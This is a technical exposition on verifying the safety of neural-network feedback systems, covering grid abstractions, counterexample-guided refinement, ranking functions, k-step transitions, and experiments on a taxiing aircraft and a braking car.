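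Another way to obtain such a proof is to find a box that no trajectory can leave. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* gives a continuous-time example with two variables and the controller u = −3x_1 − 3x_2, using boxes centred on the origin with half-widths ξ_1 and ξ_2. If the analysis uses only the range of commands over the box, it cannot prove that trajectories stay inside any of these boxes. If it bounds the command separately on each side of the box, it can prove this for boxes with ξ_1/ξ_2 between 1/2 and 5/4. If it uses the full relationship between state and command, the upper limit rises to 5/2.

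### When the cost of a grid pays off

Once the verifier has bounded the network on every cell, a new initial set, forbidden set or time horizon requires only another graph search. In recursive analysis, each new initial set requires a new bound for every piece at every step. If the analyst has kept the computed sets, a longer horizon requires new bounds only for the added steps, and a new forbidden set requires none.

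For the rotating square, the two methods require similar amounts of computation. Propagating 400 sub-boxes for 16 steps takes 6,400 box computations. A grid that extends to 3.6 in every direction contains the chained set at every step and has 72 × 72 = 5,184 cells. The grid therefore requires less computation even for a single initial set, and it can be reused for others in the same region.

In higher dimensions, analysing one initial set directly takes much less computation than building a grid. Everett and colleagues analysed a quadrotor with six state variables over 12 steps. Their fastest implementation took 0.11 seconds on the whole initial set and 1.74 seconds with the set split into 16 subsets. The split analysis requires 192 bounds, while a grid with ten divisions per variable requires a million. If every bound takes the same time to compute, the grid saves time only after about 5,200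 initial sets. An analyst can reduce the number of bounds for the grid by computing transitions only for cells that the search reaches, but a new initial set may then require more bounds.

Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box makes 64 pieces, so the 16 subsets Everett and colleagues used are too few to halve all six ranges. Direct analysis can run without splitting, but its bounds are then looser. Everett and colleagues computed reachable sets for a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. A grid with only two intervals per variable would need 2^270 cells, or about 2 × 10^81.

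## Checking whether an abstract path is real

Cell chaining and exact multi-step analysis can work together. A graph search picks out the paths that lead to unsafe cells, and a solver then analyses the network over several steps, but only along those paths. If no trajectory follows any of them, the network is safe.

### The query for a finite path

To test a path q_0 → q_1 → … → q_k, the analyst asks a solver for states x_0, …, x_k such that

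x_i lies in q_i for i = 0, …, k, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i) for i = 0, …, k − 1.

These constraints describe k copies of the network joined end to end, as in one-shot analysis, but also require each intermediate state to lie in its cell. The path is real if the constraints have a solution and spurious otherwise. For the map x + 0.3, the path 0 → 1 → 2 is spurious because its constraints include x_0 < 1 and x_0 + 0.6 ≥ 2, which contradict each other.

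When looking for a safety violation, the analyst should restrict x_0 to the initial states in q_0 and x_k to the forbidden states in q_k. Otherwise the solver may return a trajectory that starts outside the initial set or enters only the safe part of an unsafe cell.

For a ReLU network with box-shaped cells, a mixed-integer program can express the query exactly. The weighted sums in each layer are already linear. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, where z always lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0. The program adds a binary variable a and the constraints

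y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z and z ≥ 0. Setting a = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0. A network with 20 ReLUs, the size that Yang and colleagues trained on handwriting, needs at most 200 binary variables for a ten-step path.

Restricting each state to its cell usually reduces the number of binary variables. If a ReLU's input z has the same sign throughout cell q_i, that ReLU needs no binary variable in the copy of the network that starts from q_i. An analyst can compute the range of each z once per cell and reuse it for every path through the cell.

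Cell edges need some care, because these solvers generally work with closed sets. With closed cells, x + 0.3 has a trajectory from 1 to 4 along the ten-step path

0 → 1 → 1 → 1 → 2 → 2 → 2 → 3 → 3 → 3 → 4.

With half-open cells the path is spurious, because the state 1 belongs to cell 1 and every state below 1 ends below 4. Closing the cells can only add solutions, so a path that is spurious with closed cells is also spurious with half-open ones. If the closed cells do give a solution, the analyst must check whether it depends on a cell's edge.

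### What a relaxed solver can settle

Solvers are much faster if a can take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints on each ReLU then reduce to the triangle from the one-shot analysis, and the query becomes a linear program. Every real trajectory along the path still satisfies this program, so if the program has no solution, the path is spurious. A solution may not correspond to a real trajectory, because the relaxed constraints allow ReLU outputs that the network never produces.

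The spurious path R → R → L → L shows this for the tent map cut at 0.6, with L = [0, 0.6] and R = [0.6, 1]. The only ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign is relu(x − 1/2) when x is in L, where the input ranges from −0.5 to 0.1. The triangle relaxation allows its output to be as large as x/6, so the relaxed map can take any x in L to a value as low as 2x − 4x/6 = 4x/3. The linear program therefore accepts the sequence 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.533, although the tent map sends 0.4 to 0.8, which is outside L.

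Tighter ranges fix this. Following the path forwards shows that the third state must lie in [0.4, 0.6], so the ReLU's input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With the triangle for this range, the last state is at least 0.8, and the linear program now has no solution. Many solvers combine the two approaches. They relax the binary variables first, then fix them one at a time only if the relaxed program has a solution.

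To confirm that a path is real, an analyst can simulate the network from the starting state in the solver's answer. If the simulation visits the cells in order, the path is real. If it enters the forbidden set by some other route, it still proves a violation. *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, gives the corresponding rule for computed sets of next states. Sets that are too large can show that a state is unreachable but not that it is reachable, and the reverse is true of sets that are too small.

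The exact query is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved this for a single ReLU network in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex. The query is in NP because, once someone supplies the value of every a, checking the rest is a linear program. To see why it is NP-hard, take a logical formula made of clauses with three literals each, and let the state consist of one number v_i in [0, 1] for each logical variable. A literal is either v_i or 1 − v_i. A ReLU network can compute

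t = Σ_i [v_i − relu(2v_i − 1)] + Σ_clauses relu(1 − sum of the clause's three literals).

The term in square brackets is the distance from v_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. So t is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every v_i is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal. Some state in the cube therefore moves to t ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. This means that even a one-step arrow can be hard to decide exactly, and a k-step query has k times as many ReLUs. These are worst cases, and a query through small cells may leave few ReLU inputs whose sign is undecided.

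### Counterexample-guided refinement

Knowing that one path is spurious proves little if the graph has thousands of others. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses each false alarm to improve the graph:

1. Search the graph for a path to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the system is safe.
2. Test the path. If a trajectory follows it into the forbidden set, the system is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, find where the path breaks, change the graph to exclude it, and return to step 1.

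In *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues apply this to systems that combine continuous motion with switches between discrete modes. They follow the path forwards with the earlier recursion, P_i = q_i ∩ f(P_{i−1}). Where P_i covers only part of the cell q_i, they split the cell into P_i and the rest. They delete the arrow at which P_i becomes empty.

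Suppose an analyst wants to prove that x + 0.3 cannot go from cell 0 to cell 2 within three steps. The graph contains the path 0 → 1 → 2. States arriving in cell 1 from cell 0 lie in [1, 1.3), so the analyst splits cell 1 there and deletes the arrow from [1, 1.3) to cell 2. The next search finds

0 → [1, 1.3) → [1.3, 2) → 2.

This path is also spurious, because trajectories reach only [1.3, 1.6) in the third cell and then move to [1.6, 1.9). After a second split, at 1.6, the shortest path to cell 2 has four steps, which proves the claim. That path is real because the trajectory 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2 follows it.

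On an infinite state space, the refinement loop may never stop, even when less exact successor sets would lead to a proof. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with Douglas Hofstadter's MU puzzle, which asks whether a set of rewriting rules can turn the string MI into MU. The rules can double the number of I's, reduce it by three or leave it unchanged. Refinement with exact successor sets would run forever. Keeping only the number of I's modulo 3 gives looser successor sets, but three abstract states are then enough to show that MU is unreachable. The remainder starts at 1 and can only move between 1 and 2, so it never reaches the 0 that MU requires.

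Inexact sets can also prevent the check from ruling out a spurious path. Clarke and colleagues argue that if the sets are already tight, such a path indicates a very small safety margin, and that redesigning the system may be better than refining further. This advice needs checking for a network without contraction or shadowing, where such a path may not mean that the margin is small.

### Short fragments

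If no trajectory can follow some consecutive part of a path, none can follow the whole path. Finding a short impossible fragment also rules out every other path that contains it. To find one, the analyst can remove cells from the end of the path until removing another would make it possible, then do the same from the front. No smaller part of the resulting fragment is impossible, although another part of the original path may contain a shorter impossible fragment. To be sure of finding the shortest, the analyst can test every one-step fragment, then every two-step fragment, and continue until one is impossible.

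Clarke and colleagues tested this on a model of a car that steers back towards the middle of the road whenever it touches a border, and must never enter the canal beside the road. In one false alarm, the car touches the right border, starts to correct its course and then enters a particular part of the left border region. The car can make each of these two transitions, but not one after the other. Testing the whole path would have required splitting a cell on a loop, which creates a new false alarm that goes around the loop once more. Excluding the two-step fragment avoids that split.

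With an expensive polyhedral method on whole paths, verification took 185 seconds. Trying a cheaper test first reduced this to 69 seconds, and testing short fragments first reduced it to 20. The savings were larger on a cruise-control system that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead:

| Method | Time | Paths examined | Final abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool CheckMate | 728 s | – | – |
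| Whole paths, cheap test first | 495 s | 46 | 29 |
| Short fragments first | 43 s | 10 | 15 |

Checking single transitions refuted five of the ten paths, and checking two-step fragments refuted the other five. For example, a car in third gear that switches to distance-keeping mode cannot then collide.

An analyst can rule out many paths at once by finding a set of impossible fragments. If every path to an unsafe cell contains at least one of them, the system is safe. This extends the idea of a cut in a graph, which is a set of arrows whose removal disconnects two parts. The analyst can choose fragments that take little computation to test, and can exclude them by splitting cells or by recording past cells in the abstract states.

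A spurious path does not always contain a short fragment that is impossible on its own. In the ten-step path of x + 0.3 that ends in cell 4, every fragment with nine steps or fewer is possible. A trajectory from 0.95 follows the first nine steps, and one from 1.35 follows the last nine. A solver therefore has to check all ten steps together, using ten copies of the network, to prove that the path is spurious.

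### Refinement for neural policies

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann apply refinement to networks that choose actions. A known model describes what each action does, so the network supplies only part of the update. The states are lists of bounded integers, such as the positions of blocks. Given a set of linear conditions, each cell contains all the states that satisfy exactly the same ones. The method starts with no conditions and adds them as false alarms appear.

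A path can fail in two ways here. The known model may rule out the sequence of actions, whatever the network selects. Or the model may allow every action, but the network may select a different one in the state the trajectory has reached. The graph still has the arrow because the network selects the required action elsewhere in the same cell. This is also multi-step error, but the boundary between the two groups of states depends on which action the network selects.

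An exact check would need a single solver query containing one copy of the network per step. To avoid this, Vinzent and colleagues first use a solver to find a concrete sequence of states that follows the actions in the known model, without involving the network. They then run the network on each state in the sequence. If it chooses the required action every time, they have found a real violation. If it chooses a different action at some state, they refine the cells.

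The more successful refinement, witness splitting, separates s from a state in the same cell where the network chooses the required action. The other, concretization exclusion, separates s from every other state. Both methods trace the new condition backwards through the earlier actions, so that the refined graph can distinguish the starting states that lead to s.

This test can miss a violation, because a different starting state might follow the whole path. The procedure still gives a correct answer after finitely many rounds, because the state space is finite and each round separates at least two states that previously shared a cell.

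Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs on block stacking, sliding-tile puzzles and a delivery problem, with a limit of 12 hours per run. For comparison, they encoded the same 27 problems for nuXmv, a general model checker with no special support for neural networks, and tried six of its algorithms.

| Result | Witness splitting | nuXmv, all six algorithms combined |
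|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 14 | 0 |
| Found a violation | 6 | 6 |
| Undecided | 7 | 21 |

nuXmv was faster on three of the six unsafe problems. All six violations were between one and four steps long, so a search over whole sequences needed few copies of the network. The safety proofs took Vinzent and colleagues between 8.6 seconds and 11.7 hours. Concretization exclusion solved three fewer problems than witness splitting, and turning off a heuristic that searches first among cells resembling the unsafe states lost seven.

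The results support refining with many small queries, but refinement is harder for a neural dynamics model. There is no known model to generate candidate sequences with little computation, although an analyst could simulate the network from a state in q_0 and see where the trajectory leaves the path. Tracing a linear condition back through a known linear action gives another linear condition, but a ReLU network can split it into a very large number of pieces. The completeness proof also requires finitely many states.

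### Loops that no trajectory follows forever

Some properties require the system to make progress, such as eventually leaving a cell. A counterexample to such a property is an infinite path, which in a finite graph can be a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. One example is a path that repeats the self-loop on cell 0 forever in the abstraction of x + 0.3.

A query with four copies of x + 0.3 can rule out this loop, because no trajectory stays in cell 0 for four steps. If f is continuous and the cells on a cycle are closed and bounded, then by compactness some finite query rules out the cycle whenever no trajectory follows it forever. However, the analyst does not know in advance how many copies the query will need. In Collins's map, c + x + x² − 9x⁴ with c = 0.0001, a trajectory from −0.1 takes about 300 steps to pass 0.2, so a query would need about 300 copies of the map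 to show that no trajectory stays between those values.

Yang and colleagues instead delete self-loops based on sampled traces. They distinguish cells that contain an invariant set, which trajectories never leave, from cells that have a self-loop only because the time step is short. They assume that if a cell contains no invariant set, then no sampled trace has more than n points in it, and they use n = 100 for the handwriting models. This assumption implies that a cell contains an invariant set if some trace has more than 100 points in it. But deleting a loop because no trace has that many points requires the converse assumption, that a cell contains no invariant set if no sampled trace has more than 100 points in it.

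Sampling cannot establish that an abstract path is spurious. On the interval [0, 1], a network with two ReLUs can compute f(x) = min(2x, 1). The trajectory from 0 stays in the cell [0, 1/2) forever, and every other trajectory that starts in this cell eventually leaves for good. A trace has more than 100 points in the cell only if it starts below 2^(−101), which random sampling will practically never produce. If the analyst deletes the cell's self-loop, the graph appears to prove that every trajectory reaches [1/2, 1], but the trajectory from 0 never does.

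Deleting a cell's self-loop also changes the timing, even if every trajectory leaves the cell. Without self-loops, the graph for x + 0.3 has only one ten-step path from cell 0, and it ends in cell 10, while every trajectory from cell 0 is in cell 3 after ten steps. The graph can still show the order in which trajectories visit different cells. Yang and colleagues' result that every path from the starting cell goes next to cell 25 therefore means that cell 25 is the next different cell, though the model may take several time steps to reach it.

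A ranking function can prove that trajectories leave a cell, without deleting any real transition. It assigns each state x in the cell a non-negative number V(x) that falls by at least some fixed d > 0 on every step that stays in the cell. A trajectory starting at x can then take at most V(x)/d such steps. For the map x → x + 0.3 in cell 0, V(x) = 1 − x falls by 0.3 per step, so at most three steps can stay in the cell (1/0.3 ≈ 3.33).

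To verify V, the analyst only has to check that every step inside the cell reduces it by at least d. This check requires one copy of the network, however long trajectories stay in the cell. For Collins's map between −0.1 and 0.2, V(x) = 0.2 − x falls by at least 0.0001 per step, which proves that trajectories leave within about 3,000 steps. This bound is about ten times too high, but the proof avoids the query that needs 300 copies of the network.

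Ranking functions come from proofs that programs terminate. Mitra's *Progress verification* introduces such proofs through well-founded relations, under which every non-empty set of values has a least element. Real numbers can decrease forever without reaching zero, so V needs a fixed minimum drop. The values need not be single numbers. Pnueli's *Abstraction for Progress* (2004) ranks the states of a two-process program by pairs compared in dictionary order.

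An analyst can add the result to the graph. In *Computing Augmented Finite Transition Systems to Synthesize Switching Protocols*, Ozay, Liu and colleagues (2013) add progress conditions to finite abstractions of systems that switch between polynomial differential equations. For x + 0.3, such a condition would keep the self-loop but rule out any infinite path that stays in cell 0. Ozay and colleagues compute their abstractions with sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, an analyst could instead check a linear V with a mixed-integer program.

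Progress conditions remove infinite paths that are too slow, but the graph still contains paths that take the self-loop ten times or advance a cell at every step. These conditions would not help with the braking car in Cai and colleagues' experiment, where the false collisions come from paths that move too fast.

### The limit on any procedure

No procedure can remove every spurious path to an unsafe cell for every network. In the early 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent neural network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their activation function clips its input to the range from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs can compute it as relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

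The construction stores the machine's tape as two stacks of bits, each packed into one number. Reading from the top of a stack, each bit b contributes the base-4 digit 2b + 1, so the bits 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network can then handle a stack s with the following operations, where σ is the activation function:

- read the top bit b as σ(4s − 2)
- remove it with 4s − (2b + 1)
- add a new bit b with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

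For s = 13/16, the first operation returns 1 and the second leaves 1/4, which represents the remaining bit 0. Other neurons store the machine's current instruction and select the right operation. If the forbidden set consists of the states in which the machine has halted, the network is safe exactly when the machine runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it runs forever. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in 1994 that piecewise-linear maps with only two state variables can also simulate any Turing machine.

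A refinement procedure that always stopped with either a real violation or a graph free of paths to unsafe cells would decide whether the network is safe. If a known starting state leads to a violation, simulation in exact arithmetic will eventually find it, but no method can do this and also stop with a proof whenever the network is safe. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of steps, since the mixed-integer query settles the question for any fixed number.

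The construction also needs unlimited precision, because the stacks can grow without bound. A network run in 32-bit arithmetic has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle decide whether it is safe, but even two state variables can have up to 2^64 combinations of values.

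## Abstractions whose transitions cover k steps

A query over several copies of the network can refute a spurious path once a search has found it. An analyst can also run such queries in advance, for every cell, and build the graph from the answers. Write R_k(q) for a computed set that contains f^k(q), the states that the network can reach from q in exactly k steps. A k-step abstraction uses the rule

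draw q → q′ whenever R_k(q) ∩ q′ ≠ ∅.

When k = 1, the k-step graph is the ordinary graph. The soundness proof for single steps works for any k because f^k is itself an update rule, so the cells that a trajectory occupies at steps 0, k, 2k and so on always form a path in the k-step graph.

Following one-step arrows for N steps rounds the computed set up to whole cells N times. If k divides N, k-step arrows do so only N/k times, which removes k − 1 of every k returns to the grid. For x + 0.3 with unit cells, a k-step arrow adds 0.3k. Ten steps from cell 0 give these results:

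| k | Added per arrow | Paths in the graph | Paths that a trajectory follows | Final cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1,024 | 10 | 11 (0 to 10) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 32 | 5 | 6 (0 to 5) |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 (cell 3) |

With k = 2, most paths are still spurious, but they end closer to the true state. With k = 10, each transition covers a whole number of cells and no spurious paths remain.

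### How the error bound changes

The pseudo-orbit argument carries over with f^k in place of f. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f^k has one of at most L^k. With exact transitions, a path jumps by at most δ, the largest cell diameter, once every k steps. After N steps it has strayed from the real trajectory with the same start by at most

δ(1 + L^k + L^{2k} + … + L^{N−k}) = δ(L^N − 1)/(L^k − 1),

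or δN/k when L = 1. The one-step bound is larger by a factor of 1 + L + … + L^{k−1}, so longer transitions improve the bound most when the network expands distances. The table gives the bound after 20 steps as a multiple of δ.

| k | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10 | 85 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the verifier's bounds are loose, each jump grows to δ + ε_k, where ε_k is the excess of the k-step bound. Suppose this excess builds up inside the query just as one-step errors do along a path, so that ε_k = ε(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}). The total is then

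δ(L^N − 1)/(L^k − 1) + ε(L^N − 1)/(L − 1),

and only the first term, which comes from the cells, depends on k. A verifier that keeps track of how one step's output depends on its input can do better than this. One whose approximations loosen with depth can do worse.

### Comparing values of k

With exact transitions, a 4-step graph is at least as precise as a 2-step graph at the steps they share. This follows from substituting f² for f in the earlier inequality for best abstractions, (f ∘ f)^A ⊆ f^A ∘ f^A. The same holds for any two values of k where one divides the other.

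If neither step count divides the other, either graph may be more precise. After six steps of x + 0.3 from cell 0, the 2-step graph reaches cells 0 to 3, while the 3-step graph reaches only cells 0 to 2. With x + 0.5, the 2-step graph reaches only cell 3, which is correct, while the 3-step graph reaches cells 2 to 4. The 2-step graph rounds to whole cells more often, but here the rounding adds no extra cells because two steps add exactly 1, so each image lines up with a cell.

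With exact transitions, every 4-step arrow matches a path of two 2-step arrows. Computed bounds can break this relation because some verifiers are looser on deeper networks. An analyst can restore it by keeping a 4-step arrow only if two consecutive 2-step arrows also connect the same cells. This removes no real transitions, since both graphs include all of them.

### The steps in between

A k-step abstraction maps states to cells only every k steps, so it can miss forbidden states that a trajectory visits in between. Suppose f(x) = −x, the starting cell is [1, 2), and every state below −1 is forbidden. Two steps return each state to where it began, so the only arrow from the starting cell in the 2-step graph leads back to that cell. No path from it reaches an unsafe cell, yet every trajectory that starts above 1 is in the forbidden set at every odd step. A k-step graph is sound for f^k,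 but on its own it proves nothing about the steps between multiples of k.

To cover the steps between multiples of k, the analyst also computes R_1(q), …, R_{k−1}(q) for each cell q that the search reaches, and checks these sets against the forbidden set. The search doesn't continue from these intermediate sets, so their rounding error never accumulates. For x + 0.3 with k = 5, the search reaches cells 1 and 2 at step 5. Two more steps add 0.6, which gives cells 1 to 3 at step 7. At that step, one-step chaining gives cells 0 to 7, and real trajectories are in cells 2 and 3.

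Separate queries for 1, 2, …, k steps use k(k + 1)/2 copies of the network per cell, or six for k = 3. To check only safety, a single query with k copies is enough. The analyst defines a margin that measures how far each state is from violating the property, such as the distance to an obstacle, and adds a variable that holds the smallest margin so far. A ReLU network can update this variable because min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b). If this variable's lower bound after k steps is positive, no trajectory starting in cell q violates the property at any of those steps.

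Longer transitions can also make it possible to prove progress. Four steps of x + 0.3 add 1.2, so every arrow of the 4-step graph leads one or two cells forward and none is a self-loop, so trajectories must leave cell 0. Unlike an abstraction with memory, the graph doesn't record which cells they visit on the way.

### From one-step cells to unrolled networks

Cai and colleagues took the taxiing aircraft in their experiments from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) and used that paper's one-step abstraction as their baseline. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles φ to within a tolerance of 0.0001.

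Katz and colleagues then bounded the next distance p from the centre line and the next heading error θ. Sine and tangent increase over the relevant angles, so the upper bounds come from the largest values:

p′ ≤ p_max + 5Δt·sin θ_max, θ′ ≤ θ_max + Δt·tan φ_max,

where 5 is the speed in metres per second and Δt is the time step. The lower bounds use the smallest values. These formulas lose precision because the aircraft steers against its error, with φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ when the network estimates both correctly. At a given distance from the centre line, the largest heading error comes with the smallest steering angle, while the bound pairs it with the largest.

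Katz and colleagues started from all positions within 10 metres of the centre line and all headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead. The reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds.

Cai and colleagues generalised this search to k steps, which they call unrolling. Their algorithm takes an initial set, a forbidden set, a grid, a value of k and a time limit:

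1. Collect all cells that touch the initial set. Call them C_0, start a running total with them, and set t = 0.
2. For each i from 1 to k, bound where the cells in C_t can lead after i steps. Round the result up to whole cells to get C_{t+i}, and add these cells to the running total.
3. If C_{t+k} equals C_t, stop searching.
4. Otherwise increase t by k. If t is still below the time limit, return to step 2.
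5. Report that the system is safe if the running total contains no unsafe cell.

Step 2 computes all k bounds from the same set C_t, and only C_{t+k} is carried into the next round. If the algorithm stops at step 3, every later round would repeat the last one, including its intermediate sets, so the result holds for all time. If it stops at the time limit, the result covers only the steps it has computed.

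The test in step 3 is never met if the sets C_0, C_k, C_{2k}, … settle into alternating between two values, because no two consecutive sets are then equal. An analyst could instead stop as soon as every cell in C_{t+k} already belongs to at least one of the sets C_0, C_k, …, C_t. This is also enough for a proof, because every k-step successor of a cell in these sets is then also in one of them.

A backward version checks all cells at once. It first marks the unsafe cells and every cell for which the bound on the states reachable in some number of steps below *k* touches the forbidden set. It then repeatedly marks any cell with a *k*-step arrow to a marked cell. The cells left unmarked are safe. If a trajectory violates safety at step *ak* + *b*, with *b* smaller than *k*, then after *ak* steps it is in a cell marked at the start. A path of *a* arrows leads from the trajectory's initial cell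 to that cell, so the initial cell is marked too.

### The taxiing aircraft

Each step in this experiment lasts one second, the time between steering decisions. Cai and colleagues first tried to treat the equations of motion as an extra network layer. This failed because the verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to an exact analysis that represents the ReLU network's outputs as star sets, which are similar to zonotopes but have linear constraints on the coefficients. A star set keeps the link between each next state and its starting state, and the analysis can carry the set into a second step without returning to the grid.

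From the same initial set as before, the reachable set settled at 661 cells with the baseline method, 383 with tighter one-step transitions and 240 with two-step transitions. Tightening the bounds removed 278 cells, and skipping every second return to the grid removed another 143. With this second change, the total time rose from 51 to 3,955 machine-hours, a factor of 77, although the machines differed.

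A finer grid might have been a better use of that time. Dividing each variable into eight times as many intervals would shrink δ by a factor of eight, while k = 2 only halves the error bound when L = 1. The grid would have 64 times as many cells, and bounding them all would take about 3,300 hours if each took as long as before. Cai and colleagues tested a coarser grid but not a finer one. With cells twice as long in each direction and a slightly smaller initial set, the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, and both one-step methods failed. In another variant, with a less trained controller on the original grid, the one-step method with tighter transitions succeeded and the baseline failed.

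### The braking car

Multi-step transitions made more difference for the braking car than for the aircraft. With the car's convolutional controller, one-step transitions proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, two-step transitions proved 384 safe, and three-step transitions proved 2,669 safe. With three-step transitions, 3,868 cells were still undecided, meaning they were neither proved safe nor found to lead to a collision in simulation.

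For the car discussed earlier, one-step arrows let the reachable set drift one cell closer to the obstacle at every step, and rounding the speed keeps this drift going. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the constants of the released model. The car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared with no braking and by 7.93 with full braking, so each 0.05-second step reduces its speed by at least 0.127 metres per second. The slowest row of cells covers speeds from 0 to 0.3. After one step without braking, a car from this row moves at no more than about 0.17, but rounding puts its speed back to 0.3. In the graph, the car can therefore keep moving until it hits the obstacle, while every real car in the row stops within three steps.

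A path can't stay in a row of cells if k steps of braking always remove more than 0.3 metres per second of speed. This requires a deceleration above 6 metres per second squared for k = 1, 3 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 3. The car decelerates at more than 2 metres per second squared even without braking. For k = 2, about 9 percent of full braking is enough, which helps explain why two-step transitions could prove the farthest cell in the slowest row safe.

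Rounding the distance causes a separate error. It adds a false speed of up to 12 metres per second for k = 1, 6 for k = 2 and 4 for k = 3, so three-step transitions still leave a large error.

Unrolling beyond three steps took too long, so Cai and colleagues tried making the controller slower. With fewer decisions per second, the car moves farther in each step, and one copy of the network covers a longer time. These are the numbers of cells they proved safe:

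| Controller frequency | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Collisions found in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 |
| 10 Hz | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 |
| 5 Hz | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 |

With k = 3, the undecided share fell from 38.7 percent to 7.4 percent at 10 Hz and 3.5 percent at 5 Hz, even though the slower controllers crashed from more cells. These figures follow the paper's main text; an appendix table swaps the 5 Hz and 20 Hz labels.

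The time between returns to the grid explains most of the pattern. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both last 0.1 seconds, and they gave 384 and 390 safe cells. Two steps at 10 Hz and one step at 5 Hz both last 0.2 seconds, and they gave 2,892 and 2,859. Using two copies of the network instead of one to cover the same interval made little difference.

A proof for the 5 Hz controller does not apply to the 20 Hz one, so slowing the controller helps only if the engineer is free to deploy the slower version. A similar choice arises when training a neural dynamics model. A network trained on measurements 0.2 seconds apart predicts in one pass as far ahead as a 0.05-second model does in four. However, it is a different network with its own prediction errors, and it does not predict the states between measurements. If the real state can change by at most V per second, an analyst can cover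 these gaps by enlarging the forbidden set by 0.1V, since every moment is within 0.1 seconds of a measurement.

### What longer transitions cost

For slow dynamics, tripling k reduces the drift as much as cutting the cell width to a third. Cutting the width multiplies the number of cells by 9 in two dimensions and by 729 in six. Cai and colleagues report 125, 169 and 374 GPU-hours for k = 1, 2 and 3 on the 10 Hz braking car, so tripling k roughly tripled the computing time. Longer transitions seem to need less computation than smaller cells here, whereas the estimate for the aircraft was the reverse. The difference probably comes from the verifiers. Exact analysis of the aircraft's network may have to split the set again at every ReLU in the second copy, while the braking analysis propagates bounds.

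As in one-shot analysis, however, propagated bounds get looser with depth. Cai and colleagues limited this looseness by checking only bounds that lie on grid lines. For each cell, they simulated sample trajectories, found the smallest block of cells that contained all the endpoints, and used the verifier to try to prove that no trajectory from the cell ends outside that block. If the proof failed, they widened the block and tried again.

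Each additional step adds inputs to the query as well as depth, because each step has its own disturbances. The aircraft's image generator has two inputs for variation between images of the same scene, and the car's has four. A three-step query for the car therefore has 14 inputs, two for the state and twelve for the images. Halving the range of every input divides the car's input space into 64 pieces for one step and 16,384 for three.

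Treating each step's disturbance as independent may also allow sequences that never happen, such as the sun's position jumping every twentieth of a second. If a condition stays constant, all k copies of the network can share one variable for it, which adds fewer inputs and rules out the impossible sequences. Akinwande and colleagues trained an image generator whose only input for such conditions is the height of the sun, held constant within each drive, but their verification lets it change at every step.

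In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these inputs, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that the usual inputs have no physical meaning, which forces analysts to give them wide ranges and admits images that the camera would never take. In four test systems, their model narrowed the computed range of the safety margin by factors of 1.9 to 69. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. Both points seem right. The model does narrow the ranges, but the resulting proof covers fewer images.

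When f expands distances, the k-step graph can take more memory to store. The image of a cell under f^k can be L^k times as wide as the cell, so with L = 1.2, two variables and k = 10, it can cover about 38 times the cell's area. The graph is no less precise as a result, because chaining ten exact one-step arrows would reach at least as many cells. When f contracts distances, the graph gets simpler as k grows. For L = 0.8 and k = 10, an image is at most about a tenth as wide as a cell, and most cells will map into a single successor. If all of them do, every path in the k-step graph corresponds to a real trajectory.

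### Large blocks in software verification

The question of how much one transition should cover also arises in software verification. Verifiers traditionally compute a new abstract state after every program operation. *Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding* (Beyer, Cimatti and colleagues, 2009) instead merges each loop-free stretch of code into a single transition. Two operations in sequence become one, and two alternative branches between the same points become one operation that allows either. A solver then computes the effect of the whole block.

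With a limit of 30 minutes per program, analysis by single operations proved 11 of 35 correct programs, and analysis by large blocks proved all 35. On 24 programs with planted bugs, single operations found the bugs in 10 and large blocks found them in all 24. Large blocks helped most on programs with many branches in a row. For one such program, they reduced the search tree from 19,091 abstract states to 4. A network's update rule has no branches of this kind in the cell graph, so unrolling it is unlikely to help as much.

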